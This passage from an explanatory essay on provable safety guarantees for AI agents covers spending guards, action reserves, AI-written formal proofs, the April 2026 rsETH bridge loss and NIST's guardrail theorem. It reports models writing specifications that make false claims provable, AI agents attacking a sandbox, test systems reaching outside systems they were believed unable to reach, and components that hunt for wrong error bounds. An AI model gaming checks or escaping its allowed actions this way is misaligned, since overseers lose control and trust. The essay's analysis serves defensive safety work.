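Such a budget is a solvency invariant. Let b be the remaining budget and q the most the next action could lose. The guard allows the action only if q ≤ b, then subtracts the loss, so b never falls below zero. With $4,900 of a $5,000 budget gone, the guard blocks a trade that could lose $150. The proof holds for any sequence of proposals, provided that no action loses more than its q.

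The budget can also block legitimate transactions, because fees and ordinary trading costs count as losses. In a test with five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, it refused nine transactions across three sessions. The budget also resets each session, so an attacker who takes the full amount in 30 sessions can steal $150,000. A long-term limit would need a second budget that does not reset.

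The possible loss is harder to calculate for a deleted database table or an email that commits a company to a contract. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) adapts a method from insurance. The system prices each action by comparing it with a safe alternative fixed in advance, and sets that amount aside before the action runs, so two parallel calls can't rely on the same money. If the reserve can't cover the price, the system carries out the alternative. For instance, it logs a deletion instead of performing it, or drafts a large payment for a person to approve.

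The prices are statistical estimates, so the reserve covers the losses only with a stated probability. An action priced at $200 could actually cost $2,000, and the accounts would still show a solvent reserve. Payments below a cap are priced at zero, so the agent can make any number of them without reducing the reserve. Chen cites separate work on preventing agents from splitting actions, but a designer would still want a running total of small payments.

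Chen measured the reserve the system needed to release half the authority the agents asked for. This reserve ranged from 289 to 6,457 units across four environments, including airline bookings and changes to a database. In a live test with three language models and a small budget, the system prevented losses with all three. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal.

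### The gap between the proof and the running system

The theorem for the car assumes exact numbers and a supervisor that is never late. Suppose the speed sensor rounds to the nearest whole number and reads 20 m/s when the car is doing 20.4 m/s. At 42 m, the guard lets the car hold its speed, but at its true speed the car would need 43.7 m to do so safely. Rounding the speed up and the distance down fixes this, but the guard will then block some actions that are safe.

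A late check can do more damage. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s, 43.3 m from the wall, is allowed to accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check. If that check comes after 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the car needs 3.2 m more to stop than it has left. The proof has to use the longest delay the computer can produce, which may be far longer than the usual one.

Unverified parts are a third source of failure. Tether's proofs cover abstract actions, but not the translation from system calls to those actions. When Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attempt succeeded. The gaps were in the tracing, so the Lean theorems remained true.

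Ghosh's first draft had a similar flaw. The guard treated the amount the agent meant to pay as the amount the recipient got, so a token's owner could take a fee from a payment without the guard recording a loss. An independent audit found the error. The repaired guard also requires the recipient to receive a minimum amount. With that check removed, attackers took between 30% and 90% of the payment in all ten tests.

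A formal model may differ from the program it describes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, the formal models they wrote scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model mechanically, using an expert-verified translator. An easier check is to run the formal model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results, which catches some differences but cannot prove that none remain.

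### How AI cut the cost of proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to machine-checked proofs was the labour they required. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

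According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs ran to 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the average at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person could review that much, but nobody needs to because the proof checker does. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) had argued ten months earlier that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

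The proofs cover the compiled programs, so an error in the compiler cannot invalidate them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computer. This guarantee is fairly narrow, since a program that meets it can still give wrong answers.

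Smaller projects give a better idea of the time saved. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude, while a similar proof by hand took several months. In pure mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. A June talk from Lean (2026) quotes an engineer on Microsoft's cryptography library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The talk also notes that one large proof about a programming language still needed people to devise new strategies.

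### Why the specification is now the bottleneck

Unlike most systems, the 123 libraries already had tests, written by their developers, that feed random inputs to the code. Anthropic's method converts those tests into formal statements automatically. Every program should avoid crashing, so nobody had to decide what each library was for. A lending pool or a payment agent has no such ready-made statement, so someone has to decide which assets count, what the agent may buy and how far prices can move.

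An AI model can write that statement too, but a checker cannot verify that it is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a set of tests for models that translate mathematics into formal statements. One model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an agent whose formal statements were valid Lean 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

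The same thing can happen with a controller. If the theorem about the car assumed that it starts at rest and never accelerates, the proof would be easy but would apply only to stationary cars. Rewarding a model for completing proofs can encourage such changes. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes an automatic test that rejects a proof if the statement about the program's result never refers to the separate specification. The test catches some empty statements, but a proof would still pass if its specification were true of every program.

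Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. So people still need to read the specification, which is practical only if it is short. Tether's policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, but each of its seven invariants fits in a sentence or two. An operator can read the invariants and use Lean to check that the rules enforce them.

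## The assumptions behind a guarantee

A checked proof and a readable specification still leave open whether the proof describes the real system. Written out in full, a guarantee over every action is a conditional with five premises:

1. The real system follows the update rule x' = f(x, u, w).
2. Every disturbance w stays within its stated bounds.
3. The filter knows the state x, exactly or to within a stated error.
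4. The AI component can affect the system only through the admissible actions.
5. Every state in the invariant set S is one that the operator can accept.

If all five hold and the system starts in S, it never reaches an unacceptable state, whatever the AI component does. Mathematics proves only this "if … then". The premises are claims about the world, and one false premise is enough to lose the guarantee. Suppose the cash reserve holds 25, the filter allows a payout of 7, and revenue is at its minimum of 2. The day should end with a balance of exactly 20:

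| Premise that fails | What happens | Balance at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The bank charges a fee of 1 that the model leaves out | 19 |
| Disturbance bounds | Revenue is 0 | 18 |
| Measured state | The fund really held 22 | 17 |
| Complete action list | The AI component also spends 5 with a card that draws on the fund | 15 |
| The right property | The payout of 7 goes to a fraudster | 20 |

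### Testing each premise

Engineers test the dynamics model by comparing its predictions with observations. One clear contradiction refutes the model, but agreement supports it only under the conditions tested. For example, the quadcopter's certificate matched the simulator until the researchers delayed the sensor readings.

Bounds on disturbances often come from past data, which is weaker evidence than it seems. If days are alike and independent, there is an even chance that the worst of the next 1,000 days will exceed the worst of the last 1,000. A bound is more reliable if something enforces it, such as a contract that caps refunds.

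A designer can allow for a measurement error of known size. If the records may overstate the reserve by up to 3, the payout limit drops from x − 18 to x − 21, and a recorded balance of 25 allows a payout of up to 4. This margin does not protect against an attacker who can write any number into the records.

Completeness is harder to test because the tester is looking for something missing from a list. An engineer can prove that an interface rejects every action outside the list, but that proof does not cover ways around the interface. In 2026, AI systems under test acted on real outside systems that their testers believed the AI could not reach. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites these incidents as a reason for better verification.

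The last premise can fail even when every number matches the proof's predictions. For example, Aave stayed solvent throughout the wrongful wstETH liquidations of March 2026, but solvency was not the property that mattered to the borrowers.

### The rsETH loss of April 2026

Five weeks after those liquidations, Aave faced a far larger loss. It began in a different system. Kelp issues the token rsETH against deposits of ether, and copies of rsETH circulate on other blockchains through a *bridge* that uses the messaging service LayerZero. Sending 10 rsETH to another chain locks 10 in a contract on Ethereum and creates 10 copies there. Sending them back destroys the copies and releases the originals. Both operations preserve an invariant:

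rsETH locked on Ethereum ≥ copies on all other chains

The contract on Ethereum cannot read the other chains, so it relies on messages, confirmed by outside verifiers, as evidence that someone has destroyed copies. It required only one verifier for messages from a chain called Unichain. On 18 April that verifier confirmed a forged message. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), Ethereum accepted message number 308 when Unichain had sent only 307. The contract then released 116,500 of its 116,723 rsETH to the attacker. The same verifier confirmed a second forged message, for 40,000 more, but Kelp had frozen the receiving address by then.

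The attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH (worth about $221 million) in Aave and borrowed other tokens worth about $193 million. The loans passed Aave's health check, and their health factors settled between 1.01 and 1.03. A proof that no user action makes a healthy account unhealthy would have remained true throughout.

Two days later, the bridge held 40,373 rsETH against 152,577 copies, so 112,204 had no backing. Aave's losses depended on how Kelp shared out that gap:

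| | All rsETH holders share the loss | Only holders on other chains bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of each affected token | 15.12% | 73.54% |
| Estimated bad debt | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Part of it in Aave's main Ethereum market | $94.9 million | None |
| Share of WETH deposits lost on Mantle, the worst-hit chain | 9.54% | 71.45% |

The gap is the same size in both columns, but sharing it among all holders leaves Aave with about half the bad debt, because more borrowers' excess collateral absorbs part of the loss. Many borrowers owed more than 90% of the value of their collateral. If a borrower owes 93 against collateral worth 100, the lender loses nothing until the collateral falls by more than 7%. A fall of 15.12% leaves about 8 of the debt uncovered, and a fall of 73.54% leaves about 66.5.

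### Which premise failed

Aave's report concludes that its contracts, price feeds and liquidation mechanism "functioned as designed". That is true of the code, but the loss was still possible because a premise was false. The clearest failure was in the disturbance bounds, the assumed limits on influences that Aave does not choose. The loss of backing was far larger than Aave's lending terms allowed for. One commenter on Aave's forum wrote that the 7% buffer suited normal price movements but not a structural failure of the token. *[Discussion] Post-rsETH Post-Mortem* similarly criticizes Aave for judging collateral as if data on liquidity and volatility were enough. Price history could not have revealed this danger, because the price of rsETH had never reflected a theft from the bridge.

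The measured state then became wrong as well. Aave's price feed could keep reporting the pre-attack rate until Kelp decided who would bear the loss, so the contracts would have kept treating the collateral as fully backed.

The bridge's own guarantee failed because it relied on a false measurement. Its invariant holds if every release on Ethereum matches copies actually destroyed elsewhere, and the contract's only evidence of that was one verifier's attestation. A second, independent verifier would have made the forgery harder. A drift bound would have limited the damage from a successful forgery. With releases capped at 10% of the contract's balance per hour, the attacker would have got about 11,700 rsETH in the first hour instead of 116,500.

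### Freezes, a rescue and new limits

Aave began freezing rsETH about 85 minutes after the attack. By 20 April, borrowers had taken out almost all the WETH in its pools on Ethereum and four other chains, leaving less than $20 idle on each. Liquidators who seized WETH collateral could therefore receive only a claim on the pool, which made liquidation less attractive just when Aave might need it. Aave estimated in its report that a further 20% fall in the price of WETH would add only about $270,000 of bad debt across the five chains, but a 50% fall would add about $111 million.

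On 21 April, the security council of the Arbitrum blockchain froze 30,766 ETH that the attacker held there. Aave's voters also approved a temporary change to the rsETH price feed so that liquidators could seize the attacker's collateral, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*. Anyone who controls a price feed can also liquidate borrowers who have done nothing wrong, and a proof that covers every action by users does not rule this out.

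According to a funding proposal on Goverland, about 54% of the shortfall had been recovered or was recoverable, leaving about 75,000 ETH to find. Aave Labs organised a group of companies and individuals to fill the gap, and they committed roughly $300 million, according to Binance. By 26 May they had put 116,132 rsETH back into the bridge, restoring its full backing. The two bad-debt figures are therefore estimates of what Aave faced without a rescue, which its contracts did not guarantee.

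The auditing firm OpenZeppelin traced the incident to configuration and risk management and found no bug in Aave's or Kelp's code, according to ForkLog. By then, Aave's risk managers had made about 295 changes to market parameters, including lower caps. In November, LlamaRisk proposed freezing rsETH and several other tokens on Aave's main market. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) describes the aim as removing collateral that depends on bridges or on layers of other tokens. Removing such collateral would take a class of disturbances out of the model, which is more reliable than guessing a bound for them.

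### Worst-case margins for model error

When a designer knows that the model is slightly wrong, the simplest remedy is to treat the error as another disturbance. Suppose the robot that must not pass position 10 can move up to 0.5 faster than its command. With b = 10 − x and α = 1, the filter's limit on the commanded speed drops from b to b − 0.5, so at position 8 it allows 1.5 instead of 2. If the model is in fact exact, the robot stops at 9.5, half a metre earlier than it needs to.

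Bounding the disturbance at each moment can be far too cautious, because the proof must allow for a disturbance that stays at the bound forever. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead assumes that the disturbances add up to less than a fixed total D. It defines J(x) as the smallest total disturbance that could make the system fail from state x while a fixed fallback controller is in charge. If J(x) is at least D, the fallback cannot fail from x. The AI component may therefore act freely while J is above D, and the fallback takes over when J reaches D.

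Suppose surprise bills of any size can hit the cash reserve, as long as they always total less than 30. The fallback is to pay nothing. Bills totaling 30 would bring a balance of 50 down to the floor of 20, so the filter must keep the balance at 50 or more before any surprise bill. With revenue of at least 2, it can allow payouts of up to x − 48, and none when the balance x is below 48. A daily bound could not handle the same bills, because it would have to allow for a bill of 29 every day, and then no balance would be safe.

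The guarantee from So and colleagues applies to the exact J. For complicated machines, they approximate J with a neural network and support that version with simulations and tests on real robots instead of a proof.

### Error bounds learned from data

Engineers can also use measurements to bound the model's error. Suppose tests at speeds up to 20 m/s show that a car's brakes fall short of the model by at most 0.1 m/s². If engineers also assume that the shortfall grows by at most 0.02 m/s² for each extra metre per second, it is at most 0.3 m/s² at 30 m/s. The bound rightly widens away from the data, but it depends on the 0.02 figure, which the tests at lower speeds can't confirm. The same problem arises for extreme actions missing from the data.

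*Conformal prediction* bounds the next error without assuming a particular shape for the error distribution. If 99 past errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the next error will be no larger than the 95th with probability at least 95%. This holds when the past errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely.

A control loop breaks that condition, because each action affects which states come next. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) notes that the states and actions along a trajectory are not exchangeable. An AI component that chooses its actions freely makes this worse. Suppose the model is exact for 95% of the actions in the data and badly wrong for the other 5%. The conformal bound on the model's error can then be close to zero, but if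 the component always picks from the other 5%, the error exceeds the bound every time.

### What "all actions" means when the guarantee is only probable

Once probability enters, "for every action" can mean several different things. Take an AI component with 100 possible actions, each with its own error bound:

| Guarantee | What a component that looks for errors can do |
|---|---|
| Every bound is correct | Nothing |
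| With 95% probability, all 100 bounds are correct | Nothing, unless this is one of the 5% of cases where some bound is wrong |
| Each bound is correct with 95% probability | Find a wrong one and use it repeatedly |
| 95% of the errors in past data were within the bound | Choose only the kinds of action that made up the other 5% |

Only the first two guarantees protect against an arbitrary component. Under the third, if the bounds fail independently, about five of the 100 are wrong on average, and the chance that none is wrong is only 0.6%. A designer who wants all 100 to hold together with 95% probability can limit each bound's chance of failure to 0.05%, since the 100 chances then add up to at most 5%. This requires a wider margin for every action.

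Huriot and colleagues avoid the need for exchangeable data by adjusting the filter while it runs. Their filter uses a network that predicts the safety margin after each proposed action. It passes the proposal only if the predicted margin exceeds an allowance based on past overestimates, and otherwise hands control to a learned backup policy. How much of that history the allowance covers depends on a number αₜ, which changes after each step:

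αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the designer will tolerate, λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts, and errₜ is 1 if the margin was overestimated by more than the allowance and 0 otherwise. With both α and λ at 0.05, one error lowers αₜ by 0.0475 and makes the filter more cautious. Each step without an error raises αₜ by 0.0025, so 19 such steps cancel one error.

After T steps, the error rate exceeds α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λT). If α, α₁ and λ are all 0.05, this bound is 20/T, so the error rate is at most 25% after 100 steps and 7% after 1,000. The AI component can't push the long-run rate above 5% by looking for errors, because the filter responds to every error and eventually hands over to the backup.

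The method limits the rate of errors but not their timing or severity. Over 10,000 steps it allows about 500 errors, and all of them could occur beside an obstacle. What counts as an error also depends on the network's own estimate one step later, which may be wrong, and the method doesn't certify that the backup policy is safe. Huriot and colleagues therefore call this a soft guarantee. In a simulated car and a second driving task, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike its training data. The method is a good way to improve a learned filter, but it doesn't replace a proof when a single failure is unacceptable.

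### Control theory inside a language model's representation

An agent built on a language model has no obvious list of state variables. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's *latent representation* as the state, meaning the internal numbers that encode the situation. It trains a guardrail by reinforcement learning to predict which outputs will lead to harm later and replace them with safer ones. Most guardrails for language models only block outputs they classify as harmful, but refusing to act isn't always safe.

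In simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrail steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while they performed their tasks. The same guardrail can work with different models, so an operator could replace the agent and keep the guardrail.

The approach's guarantee depends mostly on its assumptions about dynamics and measurement. Nobody has equations for how a latent representation changes as the agent acts, so the guardrail has to learn them. The representation can also omit information the guardrail needs. If an agent encodes balances of 19 and 25 identically, no filter that reads only this encoding can enforce a floor of 20. To protect the reserve, a filter that reads the bank balance is simpler and much stronger. A learned guardrail makes more sense where nobody can write the hazard as a formula.

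### Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple and colleagues argued in 2024 for extending such guarantees to powerful AI in general, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a proof that the AI's controller meets the specification in that model. The largest public effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

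Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, makes the current case for it. Ammann argues that AI agents can now do much of the modelling and proof search that used to make formal methods too expensive, and that nobody has to trust the agents because a small checker verifies the result. A specification could limit how much an AI's actions raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, rather than require certainty. Monitors would check during operation whether observations still fit the model. Ammann accepts that trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people audit them.

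The programme's aims have changed. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. ARIA also cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the money to its proof tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the needed abilities anyway.

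The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. One candidate project is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Verified software from an earlier DARPA programme has already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter. But software has exact rules that a prover can read, so success there would be weak evidence that the methods work in a hospital or on a city street. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and leaves open how quickly the methods can reach them.

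### The case against guarantees in open environments

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the aim of guaranteeing an AI system's safety is incoherent, because traditional safety engineering depends on listing the ways a system can fail, and AI is by definition meant for settings where nobody can make such a list. It concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical".

That conclusion depends on the definition. The quadcopter has a learned component, and its certificate uses an invariant set to cover every order of switching without listing the flights that could go wrong. The argument is stronger about the premises. In an open environment, someone still has to decide which disturbances are possible, and the rsETH loss shows how one can be overlooked even when a market's own rules are public code. *The Alignment Trap* also recommends limiting AI systems to a level where verification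 remains feasible, which is close to what a restricted interface does.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, call hard guarantees from the technology itself "practically impossible". They want legislation and company monitoring to limit how people use AI and to deal with the consequences. They object to guarantees about what an AI system will choose to do. A payout limit is not a guarantee of that kind, so their objection doesn't apply to it, and a law could even require one.

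Proponents and critics disagree about how much of the world a model can cover before its premises become guesses. Proponents can point to growing evidence that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but that does not make the premises more likely to be true. A better test would be to run a certified system in an open setting for years and count how often its monitor detects something that contradicts the model. Until such records exist, critics have the stronger position on open environments, and proponents have it on systems with a narrow interface and well-known rules.

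### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced what it describes as a mathematical proof that some adversarial prompt can always get past a fixed set of guardrails. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with the set of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt. The proof then considers this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

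Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then output x. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. If its search succeeded, this short program would output x, contradicting the statement the checker accepted. A reliable checker can therefore never prove the statement for any x, although it is often true.

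This establishes that every checker misses some truths about how long a program must be to produce forbidden prompts. A guardrail can block a prompt without that information. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the paper does not derive this, and it is false as a general claim. A finite guardrail that accepts only ten approved, harmless questions lets no adversarial prompt through. Such a guardrail would ruin a general chatbot, so there may well be a trade-off between robustness and the range of language a system accepts, but the theorem doesn't measure it.

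Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. Part of the proof covers the case where the statement about program length is false. In that case, the theorem holds only because a checker does not verify false statements, which is not a weakness in a guardrail.

The practical warning is sound for other reasons. Attackers keep finding prompts that defeat guardrails, and Vassilev cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST advises developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

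Vassilev includes safety interlocks on actions among the guardrails, but the argument does not show that a correct interlock must fail. Incompleteness means that no checker can prove every truth, but particular theorems, such as the one about the reserve's floor, can still be proved. The payout limit reads only a balance and an amount, not the prompt, and its proof assumes that an attacker may fully control the AI component. A clever prompt could still cause a loss by leading the component to a way of spending that bypasses the limit. In that case, the proof's false assumption would be that the list of actions was complete.
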